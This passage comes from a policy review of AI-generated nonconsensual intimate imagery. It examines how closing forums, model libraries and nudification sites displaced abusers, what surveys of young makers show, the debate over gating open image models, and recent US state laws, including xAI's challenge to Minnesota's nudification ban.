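Closures of other meeting places have had similar results, though not always. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on FOSTA and SESTA, two American laws against sex trafficking passed in 2018. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed after the laws passed, and within months advertisements and visits had increased on sites outside American jurisdiction. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite studies in which bans reduced activity or abuse on the platform that imposed them.

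### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai's 2025 rule change comes closer to a restriction on access, because it removed tools rather than a place to share results. Pressure for the change came largely from payment companies. In April, Civitai stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor the following month. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency, which they spend on generating images.

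On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. In its *Policy Update* (2025), the company called this a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment partners. Civitai had hosted such models for more than two years without adopting this rule, and a payment company obtained it within weeks.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the ban, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) had counted 33,804 adapters on the site in January that carried a label for real people, or 15.27% of all its adapters. The number of deletions may be higher because people uploaded more models in the meantime, or because the ban also covered unlabelled models.

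By July more than 5,000 of the deleted models were available on Hugging Face. Volunteers had started organising an archive earlier in May, when Civitai first signalled changes, and worked faster once it announced the ban. Their chat group had hundreds of members. 404 Media found the copies by checking a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, which included a digital fingerprint of each file. This method finds exact copies that the volunteers had catalogued, but not retrained versions or files traded privately.

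About one deleted model in ten had therefore reappeared on one large public site within two months. The ban may have prevented less than nine tenths of the abuse, because people had already downloaded such models millions of times and, as Wagner and Cetinic note, the ban did not affect copies on their own computers. If the volunteers saved the most popular models first, the surviving tenth could also account for much more than a tenth of use.

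The ban probably did make things harder for newcomers. The copies on Hugging Face had generic names, so searching there for a celebrity would not turn them up. Medeiros and colleagues paraphrase a 4chan user who complained in July 2025 that people had been making new private adapters since the ban, and who could not find any for two particular celebrities. Evidently some people who knew how to make adapters had replaced the ones they lost.

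Medeiros and colleagues also tried to measure the effect on the 4chan threads they studied. Mentions of adapters, models and other resources rose briefly in July and August, which they interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, 18 days after the announcement, so they have no baseline from before the ban. The increase is also ambiguous, because people may have been sharing more files on the forum or asking for files they could no longer find.

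### Copies that nobody had to move

A larger study shows that the movement of files can easily look like the movement of people. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models from eight libraries, all advertised for purposes that at least one major library bans or restricts, mostly sexual content. Many of the models with creation dates in April 2025 were on an archive site, and about four in five of those had arrived there on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

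Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but uploaders may not have moved. All 8,318 models the researchers found on the archive were copies of models from other libraries, and they describe the copying as something the archive does itself. A few archivists copying in bulk could have produced the whole jump even if no uploader left Civitai. Civitai also gained almost as many new models of this kind in May (446) as in April (451), which suggests that uploaders stayed.

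Those monthly figures are not a test of the ban on real people, because Civitai announced it only nine days before the end of May, and 935 of the 23,947 models were for imitating real people. The researchers also updated their data in May 2026, so the monthly totals may be missing models that Civitai had deleted by then.

The archive weakens Civitai's decisions to remove models, regardless of who uploads to it. Wang and colleagues found 997 models there that Civitai had removed but anyone could still obtain. Cui and colleagues found that 98.7% of the sexual models people shared on the 4chan board they studied in early 2026 came through a single archive. Of those models, 63% had at some point disappeared from the library that first published them.

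This is better evidence of displacement than the number of copies alone, because it shows an active community sharing deleted models. Cui and colleagues conclude that libraries should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. An archive can only copy what someone has made public, so a check at upload should achieve more than a later deletion. A check would not stop people from training adapters at home and trading them privately, but fewer people can do that than can download a model.

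### Lawsuits, app stores and advertisements

Most people who use nudification tools probably could not run a model themselves, so closing these tools would be the most useful test of how restricting access affects unskilled users. But there is much less evidence on these closures than on closures of forums and libraries.

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024, and by February 2026 the office had sued the operators of 22 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Some sites have shut down, but Indicator found that ten of the leading sites together had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Visits to the main address of one widely reported site were more than double its monthly average for the previous winter and spring.

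These figures make it unlikely that legal pressure had greatly reduced the use of the leading sites by late 2025, but visits might have grown much faster without it. Nobody has constructed a synthetic control for this market, and it would be difficult to find similar websites that the pressure did not affect. ISD's later totals of 181 sites and more than 40 million unique visitors a month cannot be compared with Indicator's figures, because ISD covered many more sites and counted visitors instead of visits.

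Customers also seem able to switch easily. When one tool stopped working in October 2025, a Reddit user asked whether there was a backup. In replies that Medeiros and colleagues paraphrase, one person complained of losing unused credits but recalled that another tool used to come back after takedowns, and someone else linked to an alternative. A customer in that discussion could have replaced the lost tool in minutes, without learning anything new. ISD counted 163 sites that people in Britain could reach on 1 April 2026, so customers had many substitutes.

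App stores and advertising are routes to a tool. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudification apps after press coverage, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, but no published study seems to have measured what the apps' users did next. Removal from a store normally stops new installations without deleting the app from phones that already have it, so it should affect future customers more than existing ones.

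The same applies to advertisements, if a platform stops them. Meta promised a crackdown in June 2025, but Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* identified at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December. Stable use of the tools after Meta's promise therefore cannot show whether an enforced ban on advertising would work. Such a ban would also miss many established customers. ISD found that 52.4% of traffic to the ten largest sites came from direct visits, which usually means people typed the address or had saved it.

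Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*, which covers August 2025 to March 2026, calls nudification services "tenacious and adaptive" in the face of regulation and moderation. That describes the operators well, but a service that survives by changing its address can still lose some of its customers when it moves.

### Who moves when a route closes

The closures took different things away, so they would have affected different people.

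| What closed | What people lost | What they could still use | Who probably lost most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrDeepfakes, a meeting place | An audience, and contact with other makers | Their own models, nudification tools and other forums | People who shared or watched fakes of celebrities |
| Civitai's collection of real people, part of a library | The easiest source of ready-made adapters | Saved files, copies elsewhere and home training | Newcomers who wanted a particular person |
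| A single nudification tool | The tool and any unused credits | Many similar tools | Customers who had paid in advance |

None of these cases gives a value for d, the share of blocked acts that people carry out by another route. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured activity at possible destinations without knowing where the contributors had come from. 404 Media counted files but not the images people made with them. When xAI restricted Grok's public replies, outsiders could not count what people then made in private.

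Displacement is probably high among people who share or request this material in public, since they know the forums and can join another for free. It is also likely to be high among people who run their own models, because a closure only cuts off access to files they have not yet saved. Existing customers of a nudification tool probably switch easily too, as long as dozens of other tools remain. The British piracy study found the same kind of displacement when internet providers blocked only one site.

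Much less is known about people who stop looking or never start. These data do not include a teenager who looks for an adapter of a classmate, finds nothing and gives up, or someone who never sees an advertisement and so never learns that such tools exist. Studies of forums and archives mostly record people who persist, so they probably overstate displacement among would-be abusers as a whole.

No published study seems to have assigned access at random or followed the same people from a closed route to the next one they used. Medeiros and colleagues come closest by tracking the few 4chan users who gave names, but only on one forum and only after Civitai's ban.

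A provider could randomly choose which accounts receive a new safeguard first. This would show how many people stop trying to misuse its product, but not where they go, and the provider would knowingly leave the other accounts without the safeguard for a while. Researchers could instead compare heavy and light users' browsing before and after a block, much as Danaher and colleagues did for piracy. Wagner and Cetinic mention one suitable case, the restriction of access to Civitai in the United Kingdom in 2025. People elsewhere could still use the site and could serve as a comparison group, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

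## Surveys and interviews with people who make, suffer or build

Forums and archives rarely show which tool a person used to make an abusive image or how they found the tool. The simplest way to learn this is to ask people who have made such images. Few researchers have done so, and the most detailed answers come from only 24 young Americans.

### How young people found their tools

Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States in September and October 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Two per cent, or 24 people, said they had used technology to make a deepfake nude of someone else. Another 1% preferred not to answer.

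Thorn asked the 24 how they had learned about their tools and let them choose several answers. The most common answer was social media (71%), followed by search engines (53%) and links someone had sent them (25%). Seventy per cent had downloaded an app from their device's app store, and the other 30% had not needed to download anything.

With so few people, the true share using app stores could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, even if chance is the only source of error. Some of the 24 also told Thorn they had used ordinary photo editors or image-sharing sites, so the 70% may include people who used apps with many harmless uses. One of the named tools is open-source desktop software, which fits neither answer well. Still, given the two answers, few of the 24 are likely to have downloaded a model from a library and run it themselves.

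Many of the makers had heard about the tools in more than one way. Only 5% could not remember how they had found them, so between 17% and 42% found them through social media alone. Even a perfect ban on promoting the tools on social media would have left more than half of the group with another way of finding them.

The makers' reasons included curiosity, sexual arousal, a dare and revenge for bullying. Someone acting on a dare may well give up if the first app refuses, which supports Kamachee and colleagues' argument that a little extra effort deters many young people. Someone who wants revenge may be more persistent.

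Most of the 24 young makers had shown the picture to somebody, usually friends, schoolmates or the person in it. But only 7% had shared it with strangers, for example by posting it on a website, and 27% had never shared it. If others behave similarly, counts of public posts miss nearly all young makers.

Thorn asked about deepfakes again in November and December 2025, in a survey of 657 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 (*Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025*, 2026). Two per cent, or about 13 people, said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. Four per cent said someone had made one depicting them, compared with 6% of teenagers in the earlier survey, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A further 7% had seen a deepfake nude of another minor, and 13% weren't sure whether they had, perhaps because they couldn't tell fake pictures from real ones.

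In the newer survey, two thirds of the full sample of 1,003 minors, aged 9 to 17, had used an AI chatbot. Of those, 78% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Grok, or about 52% and 5% of all the minors. A lapse in ChatGPT's safeguards could therefore give far more young people access to an undressing tool than Grok did, without their having to look for one.

Age limits on apps would probably do little to keep young people out. Of the minors surveyed, 47% had used an app, website or platform before they met its minimum age, and 63% of those had lied about their age. Only 4% had used someone else's photo ID. Removing a nudification tool from an app store should therefore work much better than giving it an adult rating.

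### The survey of adults in ten countries

The most widely cited figure for victims comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries through the polling company YouGov. It found that 2.2% had been victims of what the survey called deepfake pornography.

The 2.2% cited by Bengio and colleagues combines three experiences. In the original study, 1.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them, 1.3% said someone had posted or sent such images, and 1.2% said someone had threatened to do so, with some people reporting more than one of these. Bengio and colleagues describe the whole 2.2% as people who reported that someone had generated the images.

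Umbach and colleagues also counted only deepfake videos, not fake nude photographs, which are what most nudification tools produce. They first asked about all kinds of sexual images that someone had taken, made or shared without consent since the respondent turned 18. They then asked people who reported digitally altered images whether any were videos and, if so, whether the videos were deepfakes. The survey took place in May and June 2023, before many of today's tools existed, so the share of adults affected is probably higher now.

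Fewer people admitted to making the material. One per cent said they had created deepfake pornography, and 1.8% said they had created, posted or threatened to post it.

Another question went only to the 28% who already knew at least a little about deepfake pornography. Of the whole sample, 0.6% said they had made it of an ordinary person and 0.5% said they had paid someone else to make it. The margins of error overlap, and some people may have done both, but paying seems to have been about as common as making. People who pay need no technical skill. Those who made it themselves may not have needed much either, but the published questions do not cover which tools they used.

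In the survey, men were more than twice as likely as women to say that someone had made a deepfake of them (1.6% against 0.7%), although nearly all the celebrity models on Civitai depict women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that some men are blackmailed with material that never appears online. They add that the actresses and musicians in many public deepfakes are less likely to take part in surveys. Surveys and counts of public material may therefore cover largely different victims.

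### Shame, silence and careless answers

People who have made sexualised deepfakes have reasons to deny it, and some don't think of what they did as abuse. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found that people interviewed in Australia understood that such images were harmful but commonly played down or denied the harm in their own case, perpetrators to justify themselves and victims to cope. With only 10 perpetrators and 15 victims, the study could explore their reasons in depth but could not measure how common each one was.

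To make honesty easier, Thorn told its respondents that their answers were anonymous, and Umbach and colleagues worded their questions about perpetrators neutrally. But Thorn recruited minors through their parents, who had to consent, and a teenager answering at home may still worry that a parent will see the screen.

Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, used the same ten-country survey to study abuse with both real and fake images. They found that 30.9% of victims had told nobody and 38.8% had reported the abuse, including to online platforms.

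People also overestimate how likely they would be to report. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 57% of young people who had not been targeted expected to report the person to the platform where the picture appeared, but only 35% of the 82 who had been targeted had done so. The company behind the tool is even less likely to hear from victims, because they often don't know which tool made the picture. Surveys also miss victims who don't know that a picture exists.

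These problems make the published figures too low, but careless or joking answers can make them too high. If one in 200 of Thorn's 1,200 respondents had wrongly said that they had made a deepfake nude, they would account for six of the 24 people counted as makers. Researchers remove people who rush or fail attention checks, but a teenager who says yes as a joke can still pass.

Asking people about others avoids some of the shame of admitting to something themselves. In the same survey, 7% said they personally knew someone who, while under 18, had made a deepfake nude of another minor. Several people can know the same maker, so this figure doesn't prove that makers are failing to admit it in surveys.

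Surveys and interviews also rely on memory, and someone who tried several apps a year ago may not remember which one produced the picture or where they first heard of it. The samples cover few countries. Thorn surveyed only Americans, and the ten-country survey included no country in Africa and only one in Asia, South Korea. People elsewhere may rely on different tools, such as bots in messaging apps.

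### What the answers imply about skill

Most of the young makers seem to have used a ready-made app or website. This fits the view in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow, 2026) that people can now make highly realistic images with "minimal technical expertise". By contrast, users of the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied also shared fine-tuned models and tutorials.

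If most makers use ready-made apps, withholding a model's weights affects them mainly by keeping that model out of the apps. Suppose 90 of 100 makers use apps and ten run a model themselves. When a developer withholds the weights of a new model, the ten cannot run it but can keep using older ones. The other 90 are affected only if the people who run their apps needed the new model.

Restricting a model to a product has probably made little difference to still pictures, because existing open models already make convincing fake nudes. The restriction could matter more for video, where a better open model might still make the output of apps that create fake nudes noticeably more convincing, and for any new ability that no open model yet has.

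Action against the apps can reach the 90 much sooner, because people can't find a tool in an app store once the store removes it. But customers can switch to another tool, so app stores, search engines and social networks would have to act against many tools at once. Flynn and colleagues similarly recommend that countries cooperate to regulate the availability of deepfake tools, searches for them and advertisements. These measures would cover the main routes that makers described to Thorn.

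The two approaches can also reinforce each other. Someone who loses an app will soon replace it if they can easily build another from open weights, so each closure should last longer when suitable weights are hard to get.

This reasoning applies best to young people who make a few pictures of someone they know. The makers in Thorn's survey were all aged 20 or under, and adults who seek CSAM may be more willing to learn how to run a model. The surveys also count people rather than pictures. If the few people who run models each make far more pictures than app users do, action against apps could protect many schoolchildren while barely reducing the number of pictures.

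### People who adapt and share models

Many users of open models depend on hobbyists who adapt them and publish the results. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 such people in the United States for 75 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees had released image models on Civitai, Hugging Face, GitHub or the chat service Discord. Seventeen had other full-time jobs, and two worked freelance and built models on commission.

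They made models for things like anime characters, photorealistic portraits, Afro hairstyles, 1980s fashion and educational materials. None listed sexual content as their main subject, so they are better evidence of how gating would affect hobbyists with harmless aims than of why people make models for NCII.

All 19 interviewees recognised that models producing CSAM or realistic images of identifiable people could cause further harm once public. Twelve wanted platforms to act firmly against seriously harmful models, while seven objected to strict rules. One, who made memes of football players, thought a ban on models of real people would treat harmless humour unfairly. Another, who remarked that "ethics are boring", blamed sexually offensive models on audience demand.

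The split between twelve and seven does not show what model makers in general think. The interviewees were volunteers, some recruited through other participants, and people with something to hide had little reason to join. In pilot interviews, Kang and colleagues also noticed answers that seemed meant to sound responsible. They changed their approach to reduce this but could not rule it out.

Several model builders objected to strict rules because they could not promise that their models were safe. They had built on models that other people had trained, often combining several, and did not know everything those models could produce. One tested other people's models with particular prompts before choosing which to build on. No platform had given them an official procedure for removing harmful abilities, so these checks depended on each person's time and judgement.

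Interviewees also thought that users should take responsibility for what they made with a published model. One had seen pornographic images made with their model against their wishes. Eight thought a tool for tracing a model's origins might help them control its use after release, and some wanted to see who was using their models and block people who misused them. Model makers could get much of this control by letting people use their models only on a library's servers, but other hobbyists could then no longer download and adapt them.

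Seventeen of the 19 interviewees relied on other model makers for help, mostly in Discord groups. Some groups expelled members who copied another person's model without credit. Interviewees took the threat of expulsion seriously because they depended on the groups for feedback and reputation. But the groups did not strictly enforce bans on models that could produce explicit harm unless the harm affected their own members.

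A library that wants to use this peer pressure against NCII would therefore have to persuade the groups to protect outsiders as well, without driving the groups away. One interviewee said that people took new rules very personally, and Kang and colleagues warn that abrupt changes could drive model makers to other platforms. Six of the 19 already shared some of their work only with people they trusted, in private channels where a library cannot inspect a model before others use it.

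## The dispute over gating open tools

The hobbyists whom Kang and colleagues interviewed would lose a lot if developers stopped publishing weights. Anyone arguing for gating has to weigh losses like these against the abuse that gating prevents, which nobody has measured well. So people who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whom to restrict: the model's developer, the library that hosts it, the company that builds an app on it, or the person who makes the picture.

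### Four positions

The strictest option is for developers to keep the weights of photorealistic models on their own servers. Companies do this more often than scholars propose it as a rule. OpenAI did it with DALL-E 2, and Shevlane's idea of structured access provides a rationale. The argument for withholding weights is strongest for video, where open models are newer and still improving quickly. Kamachee and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found about 265 times as many realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. The 2024 total must have been small to allow such a rise, and withholding new models would not remove the ones people used in 2025.

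Kamachee and colleagues would accept open weights if developers filter sexual content out of the training data, train the finished model to resist misuse, test it against harmful fine-tuning, and try it out in stages before publishing it. In their view, a developer that skips these steps contributes to harm it could have foreseen and reduced.

Others would leave general-purpose models open and act against the libraries and apps that turn them into tools for abuse. Kapoor and colleagues take a similar view, favouring action against models tuned for NCII over trying to stop image models from spreading. This approach spares most hobbyists, but it depends on libraries and app stores, which have often failed to enforce their own rules.

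The lightest option is to punish only the people who make or share abusive images. In Canada, xAI argued that users were responsible for what they made with Grok. But victims can rarely use laws against perpetrators if they don't know whom to accuse. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites testimony that more than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is.

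Laws against making the images can also be vague about who counts as their creator. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* points out that several American states have criminalised creating AI-generated intimate images without clearly defining the term. If a customer uploads a photograph to a website and receives a fake nude, "creator" could cover the customer, the website's operator, or the developer of the model behind it.

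Few people hold only one of these positions. Kamachee and colleagues want libraries to police what they host and developers to add safeguards, and almost everyone in the debate would punish anyone who deliberately makes NCII. They disagree mainly about how much to restrict people who have done nothing wrong.

### What gating would cost honest users

Outside researchers need a model's weights for some of the most useful safety tests. Creţu and colleagues had to fine-tune Stable Diffusion to show that people could train it to generate a character absent from its training data, and a provider could have refused to allow that experiment on its servers. The Columbia Convening, a 2024 programme of talks among more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, concluded that openness can improve safety because outsiders can examine a model and build their own defences for it (François and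 colleagues, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, 2025).

A provider could answer this objection by giving weights, or a less restricted interface, only to vetted researchers. But the provider would choose whom to admit and could turn away its critics. Researchers could still develop new tests on existing open models, though those models can't show how well a new closed model resists attack.

If open tools were gated, artists and small firms would lose control over them. According to Solaiman and colleagues, people who run a model on their own hardware can adapt it without restriction and keep using the same version, and they may pay less over the long term. A studio that spends two years on an animated series needs its characters to look the same from the first episode to the last, but the provider of a hosted model could replace it halfway through. Some of Kang and colleagues' interviewees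 had made models for Afro hairstyles or 1980s fashion, which a large company might never have thought worth making.

A fine-tuning interface meets part of this need. The studio could train a private version of a hosted model, and the provider could check the training pictures for abuse. This would suit many businesses, though they would have to accept the provider's terms and prices. It would work poorly for hobbyists who give their adapters away to strangers. If new models were gated, both groups would still have today's open models, so their loss would grow gradually as hosted models improved.

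Privacy is harder to preserve. Solaiman and colleagues note that local use protects sensitive data, and a doctor who wants to illustrate a patient's injury has good reason not to send the photograph to another company. But any measure that hides the patient's photograph from a provider would also hide a photograph of a classmate uploaded for abuse. A setting like OpenAI's Zero Data Retention is a compromise, but the customer has to trust the provider to honour it, and it makes abuse harder to spot.

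Gating would also restrict lawful sexual content. A provider usually can't tell whether the adult in a picture consented, so refusing everyone is safest for its reputation, even though that includes people who want pictures of themselves. Consent checks could reduce the problem, much as PatientDesk's spoken sentence does for voices, but people may be especially reluctant to prove their identity to a company that makes sexual images. Invented characters need no consent, so a provider could allow them and block uploaded photographs, though some of the characters might look like real people.

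The broadest objection to gating is that it concentrates power. If only a few companies hold the best models, they decide what everyone else may make. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that open models spread that power, encourage innovation and make the technology more transparent. They add that some seemingly neutral rules, such as liability for what later users do, would burden open developers more because they have no control over those users.

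A provider with full control over every request can still police misuse badly, as xAI did with Grok. Supporters of gating can reply that xAI changed @Grok's behaviour almost overnight once it decided to, and that regulators knew which company to contact. Both points are sound, but the outcome depends on the company's willingness to act, and xAI rejected the Canadian commissioner's recommendation to suspend its image tool.

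Competition among hosted providers would make relying on any one of them less dangerous, but it would also give blocked users more places to try. The objection about power therefore matters even to people who care only about preventing abuse.

The drawbacks of gating arise mainly when a rule covers general-purpose models, because the same weights serve both an animation studio and a nudification site. Closing a site that offers only nudification would leave those models as open as before, so none of these objections is a defence of nudification tools.

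### Staged release

Releasing a model in stages is meant to keep most of the benefits of openness while the developer looks for problems. Kamachee and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The developer can first run a trial on its own servers with a limited number of users, or offer a fine-tuning interface before publishing the weights. Both let the developer see how people use the model and fix weaknesses while it still controls every copy. If the trial showed that users could easily make sexual images of real people, for example, the developer could apply unlearning before release.

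How a developer runs a trial matters more than whether it calls something a trial. Stability AI held a trial of Stable Diffusion, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that it tested for NCII during it. The weights also leaked early, which shows that a developer needs good security to run a long trial.

A trial may also be a poor guide to later misuse. People who know that a company is recording their requests have a reason to behave, and someone who wants to make abusive images can wait for the weights. Techniques that other people invent later can also change the risk. The technique for training Stable Diffusion on a few photographs of one person appeared only after the model's release, so a trial of the original model would not have revealed that danger.

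Staged release is therefore better for finding faults that ordinary users run into than for predicting what determined people will do with the files. It would be more valuable if the developer committed in advance to withholding the model if the trial produced a specified result. Otherwise, a company that has promised an open model and spent months preparing it will be tempted to treat the trial as a formality. A large company can also afford a long trial more easily than a university group can, since hosting a popular model is expensive.

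### What model libraries should do

Libraries can act after a developer has published a model, but they have to decide which models to remove. Gorwa and Veale explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) why this is harder than moderating pictures. A model can contain illegal or harmful material memorised in training, and it is also a tool that people can use in ways its maker never intended. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but may have to run a model many times to find out what it does.

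One example from 2022 is GPT-4chan, a language model that the researcher Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from 4chan's politics board. Kilcher used it to post more than 30,000 messages there and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy covering the case. The company's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings, but with its demo page and the one-click button for running it disabled. Staff later decided to block access altogether. One user objected that a model was only a tool.

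The first offer would have closed the indirect route and left the direct one open. People with technical skill could still have downloaded and studied the model, but casual visitors could not have produced abuse in their browsers. A library could treat an image model with both legitimate and harmful uses the same way. This would be a poor solution for an adapter made to undress a particular person, because the adapter has no legitimate use to protect and one skilled user could build an app that let everyone else use it.

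Gorwa and Veale wrote that model libraries fell into a regulatory gap in 2023 because neither the main rules for platforms nor those for AI were written with them in mind. They wanted libraries to act as careful, fair and proportionate regulators. Kamachee and colleagues go further, arguing that a library amplifies the harm if it does not actively look for and remove models designed for NCII. They cite cases in which Hugging Face left such models online for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

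Asking the company to respond faster to complaints would be a modest demand, since it would act only on models that somebody had already identified. Checking models at upload, which Cui and colleagues favour, would prevent more harm. A library could at least compare each new file's fingerprint with those of files that it or another library has removed. That would catch exact copies, such as those 404 Media found on Hugging Face, without anyone having to judge the model again.

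Broader checks would flag more harmless models by mistake. The search terms that Kamachee and colleagues used to look for abusive models include "realistic" and "girl", which many people also use when uploading harmless ones. A ban on every model of a real person is easier to apply, but it removes models used for football jokes as well as those used for sexual deepfakes. Libraries could reduce these errors by hearing appeals, as social media companies do, but they would need to pay people to review them, and most adapters earn the libraries little.

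### What American lawmakers have chosen

Federal advice in the United States has favoured leaving weights open. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, to study the issue. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the publication of weights for now, but collect evidence on the risks and be ready to act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, went further than the NTIA and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models.

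States have passed laws on intimate images that apply to some of the companies behind the tools. The Arkansas General Assembly adopted Act 827, *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature*, in April 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly create or distribute a realistic sexual fake of an identifiable person without consent. It also lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of the image generator if the picture came substantially from a prompt and the company lacked "reasonable safeguards".

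The word "developer" appears to cover a company that published weights and never saw the request. The Act does not define reasonable safeguards, so a court would have to decide whether a filter that users can delete counts as one, or whether an open developer should also have filtered its training data. It may also be unclear whether tools that take only a photograph and the press of a button meet the condition that the picture came from a prompt.

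Arkansas also lets victims sue the provider or developer of the technology used, and that clause does not repeat the condition about safeguards. Under a literal reading, a company with safeguards could win against the attorney general and still face a victim's claim over the same picture. Lawmakers may not have intended this, and courts could read the two clauses together.

Minnesota took a different approach in May 2026 and banned the capability itself. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting people access, download or use it to "nudify" a picture or video. Nudifying means showing an intimate part that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the identifiable person depicted. The law also bans advertising such tools. The attorney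 general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

The law exempts tools that require technical skill from the user, defined as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in controlling the output. This clearly protects ordinary photo-editing software, but its effect on open models is less certain. Installing an image model takes skill, but the definition concerns skill in shaping the picture, and once a model with a simple interface is installed, the user may only need to type a sentence. It is also doubtful whether a developer still "controls" a program that other people downloaded years ago. The ban therefore applies much more clearly to apps and hosted products than to model weights.

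Lawmakers had heard from three women who had all been targeted by a man they knew and trusted. According to the state's memorandum, one testified that he had made sexual images and videos of her and more than 80 other women, and had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. All but one of the state's legislators voted for the bill. The ACLU of Minnesota, which usually defends free speech, also supported it (*HF 1606*, 2026).

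A bill that the Utah Legislature passed in 2026 prohibits generation services and platforms from distributing fake intimate images unless they have obtained and verified the consent of the person shown. Its safe harbour protects services from liability if they use reasonable safeguards, which gives a hosted provider a clearer reason to invest in safeguards than Arkansas's victims' clause does.

| Rule | Whom it can reach | Access route it affects most | Main gap |
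|---|---|---|---|
| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish NCII, and platforms that host it | None directly, since it applies after someone has made the image | Images that people make and keep |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Makers and distributors, plus providers and developers of image generators | Hosted products, and apparently open weights | No definition of reasonable safeguards |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Owners of tools, and their advertisers | Apps and products that need no technical skill | Skilled users of open models |
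| Utah's bill | Generation services and platforms | Hosted products | Tools whose operators cannot be found |

The last gap affects all four rules. An anonymous operator abroad can ignore an American court, whereas xAI has offices, assets and a reputation to protect. These laws may therefore change the behaviour of large companies more than that of sites built only for abuse. That would still be useful given what happened on X, but web hosts and payment companies would be left to deal with most nudification tools.

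### The lawsuit over Minnesota's ban

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the right to free speech in the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The district court refused to suspend the law at once and, on 4 September, refused again to suspend it for the length of the lawsuit. The state's press release, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), quotes the judge's finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI's long wait suggested it did not face irreparable harm.

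The September ruling did not discuss how likely xAI was to win on the merits, according to AI Challenge Watch's timeline of the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so it did not establish that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October a federal appeals court halted the law while the case continues, Reuters reported in *US appeals court blocks Minnesota’s AI ‘nudification’ law for now* (2026). The appeals court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to an account of CBS News's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Neither decision therefore does much to settle whether a state may ban such a tool.

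The law had an effect before the appeals court halted it. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that Grok's image tools already worked differently for users in the state when the court considered xAI's request. The developer of an open model could not have made such a change to copies already on Minnesotans' computers.

### Banning a capability or punishing its use

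The free-speech objection is that banning a tool that can make both lawful and unlawful pictures also stops people from using it lawfully, whereas a law against sharing intimate images without consent punishes people for a harmful act. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)* describes Minnesota's ban as a move from punishing the act to banning the tool, and predicts a constitutional challenge for that reason.

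Minnesota's law strengthens the objection because it never mentions consent. *Nudification stories*, by Masnick and Moody, quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who read the law as forbidding Grok to turn a picture of her in a sundress into one in a bikini, even at her own request. The law takes its list of intimate parts, which includes the inner thigh, from the state's code on sexual crimes. xAI argues that the ban also covers shirtless men, medical and religious illustrations, political parody and pictures that nobody shares.

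Minnesota already had a narrower law, a statute against sharing private sexual images, which its Supreme Court upheld in 2020 in *State v. Casillas*. As Masnick and Moody recount, the court relied on the statute's limits: it covered only private images shared intentionally and without the subject's consent, and it exempted speech such as journalism. The nudification ban has almost none of these limits. They also worry that if the courts strike down a badly written law, people may conclude that the apps themselves are acceptable.

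The level of scrutiny could decide the case. American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, so the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the narrowest means. Content-neutral laws face a milder test. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the milder test applies because the law regulates what a product can do and because nudity by itself expresses no idea. It compares nudification tools to tools for breaking digital locks, which courts have let the government restrict even though they consist of computer code.

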